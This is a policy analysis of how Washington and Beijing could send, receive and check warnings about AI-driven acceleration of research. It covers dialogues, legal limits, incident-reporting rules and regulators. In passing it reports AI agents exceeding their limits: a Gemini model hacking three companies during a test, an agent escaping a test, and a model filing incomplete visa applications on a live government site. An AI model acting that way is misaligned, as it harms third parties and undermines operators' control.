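The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, holds a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, leads the Americans, and Xu Lin, a former official of China's state planning commission, leads the Chinese. After each round, the two sides write up their points of agreement, and the organizers send the text to agencies in both governments, according to the committee.

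NCUSCR's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2026), from the dialogue's eighth round in October 2025, recommends a high-level dialogue on loss of control among "leading labs and AI safety experts", free of pressure from the wider relationship. It also calls on the two governments to promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers, and to set up contact points that would outlast changes of government. The members would have had little reason to call for talks between labs if they had known of any. None of the eight Americans listed as delegates worked for an AI developer.

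They also noticed a translation problem, because the Chinese word *ānquán* can mean either safety or security. If an American official introduced the sample warning as an AI safety matter and it was translated literally, it might go to the people in Beijing who handle security threats.

### Strengths and weaknesses of unofficial talks

R. David Edelman, an MIT scholar on the American team at the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, gave the usual case for them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Experts can explore where policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" and can adopt or reject the resulting ideas. Experts can also spend a hundred hours discussing one subject, which officials have no time to do. Edelman thinks the arrangement depends on the two governments' shared interest in avoiding conflict, not on trust between them.

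People also speak more freely in such meetings. Meserole attributed this to privacy and to the dinners around the formal sessions. Those dinners built friendships that lasted through the pandemic, when the teams could meet only by video. Schneider's scenarios let people discuss AI and nuclear war without accusing anyone.

The governments held no AI dialogue for over two years after Geneva, but the Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting, in Munich, Dubai and Munich again. Xiao said, however, that each new round of sanctions made the discussions harder.

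The main weakness of these dialogues is that no participant can commit a government. Edelman concedes that track two can never claim more access than track one. Track 1.5 talks come a little closer to government, but officials attend them only in a personal capacity. Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society took part in a track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026 with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

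Some of the American members' government ties are also out of date. Kahl served under Biden, Hass worked on Xi's state visit during Barack Obama's presidency, and Blair left his intelligence post in 2010. They know a great deal about China, but the Trump administration has little reason to confide in them. The group of participants is also small, and some belong to more than one dialogue. Xiao Qian is in both the Brookings–Tsinghua and the digital economy dialogues, so an American who heard the same thing from Chinese contacts in each might have heard it from her both times.

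A private remark can also be mistaken for an official signal. Because Chinese think tanks work closely with the state, Americans may take a comment from a CISS scholar as a message from Beijing, especially if team members who won't give their names are in the room. Chinese participants can make the same mistake. If an American researcher says over dinner that AI now does most of the work in his laboratory, a Chinese guest who has to write a report on the trip might describe this as an American warning. The US government would not know that Beijing had received a warning, and if no acceleration followed, Beijing would have a reason to doubt the next one.

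### The specimen warning among friends

If American officials asked Kahl to pass the specimen warning to Xiao, he would almost certainly have to telephone her, because the teams meet for about four days a year. She would understand most of his terms and could send a note to her government contacts that day. Like Yao in the IDAIS case, she could not answer on China's behalf.

The deniability that makes these talks useful would also make a warning less credible. Washington could disown a false warning from Kahl with almost no consequences, so Chinese analysts would have to allow for frequent bluffing. As in the first section's example, the warning would then change their estimate only slightly. They would also wonder why Trump's officials had chosen someone from Biden's Pentagon.

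The dialogue would be far more useful for rehearsing a warning. At the next round, Schneider could write a scenario in which a laboratory in an unnamed country cuts a research program from twelve months to three. Mixed teams would decide whether to tell the rival, and then what they would believe in the rival's place. American drafters would learn from the Chinese players' questions what the real message should answer. Meanwhile, the glossary teams could define research acceleration, "moderate confidence" and Washington's use of "super intelligence". Their first glossary came out at least 18 months after they had worked through 25 terms together, so they would have to start well before anyone needed the definitions.

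### What a laboratory employee could lawfully say

Someone who works at the laboratory would be best able to answer Beijing's technical questions, but American law limits what that person could say. Export rules treat giving a foreigner controlled technical information as an export, even in a conversation in the United States, but they do not cover published information. The table gives the likely legal position for an American employee talking to a Chinese researcher, though lawyers could dispute the middle two rows.

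| What the employee might say | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Figures the company has published, such as OpenAI's on agent working hours | Lawful |
| An unpublished remark that research has sped up sharply | Needs the company's permission, but probably no export license |
| How the agents plan and run experiments | Needs the company's permission and possibly an export license, which is much more likely if the listener works for a blacklisted company such as Zhipu |
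| That US agencies believe research is four times faster | A crime if the agencies had classified the judgment and the employee learned it through a security clearance |

Without the company's permission, the second and third remarks could breach a confidentiality agreement or pass on a trade secret. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, someone who passes on a trade secret knowing it will benefit a foreign government, or a body it controls, faces up to 15 years in prison. A state university might count as such a body. An employee who contacted Chinese officials to influence their policy would also have to consider the Logan Act of 1799, which bars private citizens from some dealings with foreign governments, although no court has ever convicted anyone under it.

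Companies are likely to be stricter than the law requires. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that in June 2026, after Washington restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's top models, the company shut off access for everyone because it could not reliably comply. After that episode, a company lawyer would probably tell employees not to discuss research speed with Chinese counterparts at all.

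Chinese researchers face vaguer rules. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023, the month of the first Geneva meeting. It covers documents and data related to "national security and interests" but does not define those interests, so an engineer in Shanghai could not be sure whether it was legal to answer a question about his own laboratory's progress.

The American government could remove most of the obstacles on its side by authorizing a named employee to join an official call. The employee could then say, without describing how the agents work, how much of the fourfold speed-up came from extra chips. The 2023 meetings are a partial precedent, because the White House knew about them in advance. But export licenses usually take weeks, so the Commerce Department and the laboratory's lawyers would have to clear a list of permitted answers before there was any acceleration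 to report.

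## Which bodies could send, receive and check a warning

The specimen warning relies on a judgment by "United States agencies", but no American agency is known to be responsible for making it. Federal law doesn't require companies to report how fast their research is going. In Beijing the message would reach trade officials first, and the people who could judge it work elsewhere.

### What Washington would learn from a laboratory

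The federal government sees new models mainly through an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order does not mention AI research, so a model that was very good at improving other models but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

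The order disclaims any power to license models, but companies have reasons to cooperate. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's top models ten days after Trump signed the order, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, has since threatened uncooperative laboratories with export controls, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The administration finished the detailed terms of access in August but has not published them, so officials may see more than the order suggests.

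Access to a model before release shows officials what it can do, but not how its maker has been using it. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research, and plans to release it in June. Officials might first see it in May, after four months of internal use. At the specimen laboratory's speed, the laboratory would by then have done research that would have taken sixteen months at the old pace. Testers could find out in 30 days whether the model can run experiments, but they would need the laboratory's project records to learn how much time it had saved.

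The US government's main civilian AI testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was recently renamed. It has voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

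CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials said that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. That would shorten the path from a tester to the president, but it would also give Chinese readers a reason to discount the center's findings.

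### What companies have to report

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report even an AI agent's escape from a test. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and then emailed a public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Companies this slow to report a break-in, which the victim might discover anyway, would probably be slower to report a success in accelerating AI that nobody outside could see.

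Since September the White House has tried to speed them up. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, signed an accord with Trump that commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In October Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, told companies to disclose incidents immediately. It acted after Anthropic revealed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website because a practice form had failed to load.

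Days later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on what to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's main term, "control incident", as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The guidance also covers near-misses. The table shows how these arrangements and the state laws would apply to the laboratory in the specimen warning.

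| Arrangement | Who hears | What it covers | Must the specimen laboratory report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | NSA and other agencies | Models with strong hacking ability, before release | No, it is voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company's own board | Audits of the company's controls | No |
| Federal guidance, October 2026 | The NSA and two civilian agencies | Control incidents and near-misses | No, its agents did as instructed |
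| California's SB 53 | State emergency office | Critical safety incidents, and catastrophic risks from internal use | Only if it sees a catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | State authorities | Much the same incidents as California, within 72 hours | No, it has had no incident |

California's reporting rule comes closest to covering AI acceleration. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so a company could honestly conclude that research running four times faster posed no such risk. If a company did report one, the law would not require state officials to pass the summary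 to the White House.

The same law protects employees in safety roles who report catastrophic dangers to federal authorities. A researcher could therefore be the first to warn the federal government.

Several groups want to close the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into internal deployments. But a candid report is also useful to other people. Hoefer notes that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use an incident report to establish what a company knew and when. A report of acceleration would carry less legal risk, but competitors and investors would want to see it, and Anthropic filed for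 a stock market listing in October.

The Force may still fill the gap itself. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is designing the Force's reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. An acceleration could only come under "other issues". The Force adopted its charter on October 15, so its 120 days run out on February 12, 2027, and until then Michael could add research speed to the list without waiting for Congress.

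### Who could approve the message

Most of the people who would have to agree on a warning already sit on the Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bessent has the most complete view of them, because his department helped design the access scheme and he leads the AI dialogue with Beijing.

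Neither the executive order nor the Force's published plans specify who may tell a foreign government about an AI advance. In practice it would almost certainly be Trump, who could approve the message in a single conversation. Clayton's office would have to clear any classified judgment for release to China. The company might object, because the order subjects the government's access to nondisclosure requirements. Officials who learned of the speed-up through that access could need the company's consent to pass it on.

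American officials have approved the release of intelligence to rivals before. A 2015 directive requires intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, of specific threats to kill or kidnap them. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall. The directive would not cover an AI acceleration, which threatens no particular person. But the episode shows that Washington can send a sensitive warning to a hostile government within days, and that a true warning can still fail to prevent harm.

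The NSA has the best mix of technical skill and access on the American side. It tests models, and its director can take a finding to Clayton or to the Pentagon's leaders. Its tests measure hacking ability, though, so it would need CAISSI's staff and the laboratory's engineers to judge a claim about research speed.

Some invented figures illustrate where an American warning would most likely fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the laboratory tells the government in time, a 70% chance that the agencies then reach a judgment, and a 50% chance that Trump approves a message. Suppose also that the message has a 90% chance of reaching He Lifeng, and a 60% chance that someone in Beijing understands it within the deadline. The chance that every step succeeds is about 6%. A perfect hotline would leave it at about 6%, while a reporting rule that doubled the chance of the laboratory telling the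 government in time would raise it to 11%.

### Who would read it in Beijing

Once the warning reached He Lifeng, his staff would have to find someone to judge it, and the obvious candidates differ a good deal.

| Body | Its part | Could it judge the claim? | Route to the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry | Supports the trade talks that include the AI dialogue, and runs export controls | No | He Lifeng |
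| Foreign Ministry | Led the Geneva talks and handles AI at the United Nations | No | Wang Yi |
| Cyberspace Administration | Registers public AI services and receives reports of cyber incidents | In part | A Communist Party commission that Xi chairs |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents Chinese AI safety research abroad | Yes, through its members | Its members' personal contacts |
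| State-backed laboratories | Train and test models | Yes | The ministries and cities that fund them |

The Commerce Ministry would be an awkward first recipient because it also administers China's controls on rare earths, which Beijing has used as leverage against American chip restrictions. Like He Lifeng, its officials might see the warning as an opening bid in a negotiation. The Foreign Ministry would look for a diplomatic motive. Neither reaction would help establish whether research had sped up.

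The Cyberspace Administration comes closest to having both skill and access. It also serves as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi has chaired since 2014, so it has a direct route to him. It can demand answers from companies, and it guides the committee that writes China's AI safety standards. But its experience is in censorship and network security, so its officials could easily mistake the specimen warning for a report of a threat to Chinese networks.

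The people who could check the arithmetic behind a warning are in the association and the laboratories. The association brings together universities, state research institutes and laboratories, among them the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry that tests AI products. But the association has no power to order a company to open its records. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most relevant experience because it tests for dangerous capabilities, but a laboratory director ranks too low to advise the leadership unless asked.

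The quickest arrangement would be for He Lifeng to send the warning to the Cyberspace Administration and a few laboratory scientists at the same time. Otherwise the trade officials could spend most of the 72 hours deciding who should handle it.

### What Chinese rules and documents cover

China has strict deadlines for reporting cyber incidents. Under rules in force since November 2025, most companies must report a serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. In the gravest cases, the province must then tell the national regulator within another hour. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour. California gives AI developers 15 days to report most incidents.

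The speed is useful only for the events the rules cover, which are incidents that damage networks, data or the services that depend on them. The rules grade these incidents by measures such as financial loss and the number of people whose data leaked. Beijing might hear the same day that an AI agent had wrecked a Chinese hospital's records, but the rules would not require a laboratory to report that its agents had quietly cut a year's research to three months.

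China's rules on AI also focus on products offered to the public. Beijing can veto AI products for use by its citizens, according to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank. Companies must register services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. But the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organizations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Washington and Beijing therefore both scrutinize models headed for public release much more closely than models that stay in the laboratory.

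Chinese official documents discuss loss of control more openly than these rules suggest. The national *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Its second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Xi has called for early warning and emergency response systems since at least April 2025, when he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks.

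These texts would give a Chinese official grounds for taking an AI warning seriously. But like the scientists' red lines, they deal with AI that escapes its makers' control. An American drafter would have to connect acceleration to that risk by explaining that if research speeds up fourfold, officials have a quarter of the time to notice that a new model is dangerous.

### A warning from Beijing

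Beijing would learn of an acceleration most easily at a state-backed laboratory, because the laboratory's funders can ask for progress reports. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do much of China's strongest work, and their filings cover only services offered to the public. But few Chinese executives would refuse to answer a direct question from the central government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting that Xi held with business leaders in February 2025.

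How much Beijing already knows is disputed. In September, US agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation and said it had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness", as Lim and Kok reported. Beijing called the accusation groundless. The agencies published no proof that officials knew, and a government can be aware of a common practice without following any one company's research.

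Chinese officials have reasons to withhold bad news, but an acceleration would be good news. A city government that had funded a laboratory would be eager to report that it was working four times as fast. The leadership might therefore hear of an acceleration quickly, but in exaggerated form. Beijing would need to make its own check before warning a rival, and the association has no authority to carry one out.

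If the check held up, Beijing could easily send the warning through He Lifeng and Bessent. Bessent could put it to the Force the same day, and the NSA could start work on it. Washington would have better evidence for judging a Chinese warning than Beijing would for judging an American one, because Chinese companies release the weights of many of their models. CAISI published a long evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. American testers could check whether the next Chinese release was as strong as the warning implied, although they might have to wait months for it.

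Beijing probably would not send a warning. Xi would make the decision, and he would have to expect more American chip controls in response. An unpublished result at a state laboratory might also count as a state secret. But if rumors about a Chinese laboratory had already reached Washington, the leadership might rather give its own account than leave American officials to guess. It might also be more willing to report a dangerous loss of control than a success, because its own documents treat loss of control as a shared problem.

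### Contact between the testing bodies

American and Chinese testers have had little known contact. In April 2025 experts from both countries' AI safety institutes attended a research conference in Singapore that produced a list of priorities for safety research. There has been no public sign since then of a joint test by CAISI and the Chinese association, though their staff could have met without announcing it. In 2024 the United States helped found an international network of government testing institutes that includes Britain, Japan and Singapore but not China.

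CAISI's instructions make contact harder. When the Commerce Department renamed the center in June 2025, it told CAISI to assess the capabilities of "adversary" AI systems and look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in them. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and found that agents built on the most secure one were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. Whether or not that finding is right, Chinese scientists would be wary of sharing their own results with the center that published it.

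The best argument for contact is that it would let the two governments measure the same thing. Suppose American testers report that a model's agents achieved 30% of the gain from a human-written training technique, and Chinese testers report 15% for another model. The first model may be better at research, or the American testers may have given it more chips and better tools. The two teams could find out by running the same test on one open-weight model. If they again got 30% and 15%, both would know to allow for the difference when they read each other's scores.

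AI safety talks could also benefit Washington by offering insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as former US officials argued in July (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing can read this argument too, which gives Chinese testers a good reason to say as little as possible.

Shared testing could give away a lot of sensitive information. A score on an unreleased model would show a rival how far ahead the model's maker was, and a method for getting around a model's safeguards would work as well for an attacker as for a tester. Test questions would also lose their value if a developer trained its models on them. Most of these objections apply to secret models and to tests of weapons or hacking. They apply much less to a comparison on an old open model, which would reveal something about the testers' methods but nothing about anyone's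 latest system.

Even a perfect comparison would not measure how long a whole research program takes. To measure that, the two bodies would need to agree on how to adjust a research timeline for extra chips. They could practice on published projects from both countries, with Singapore as host.
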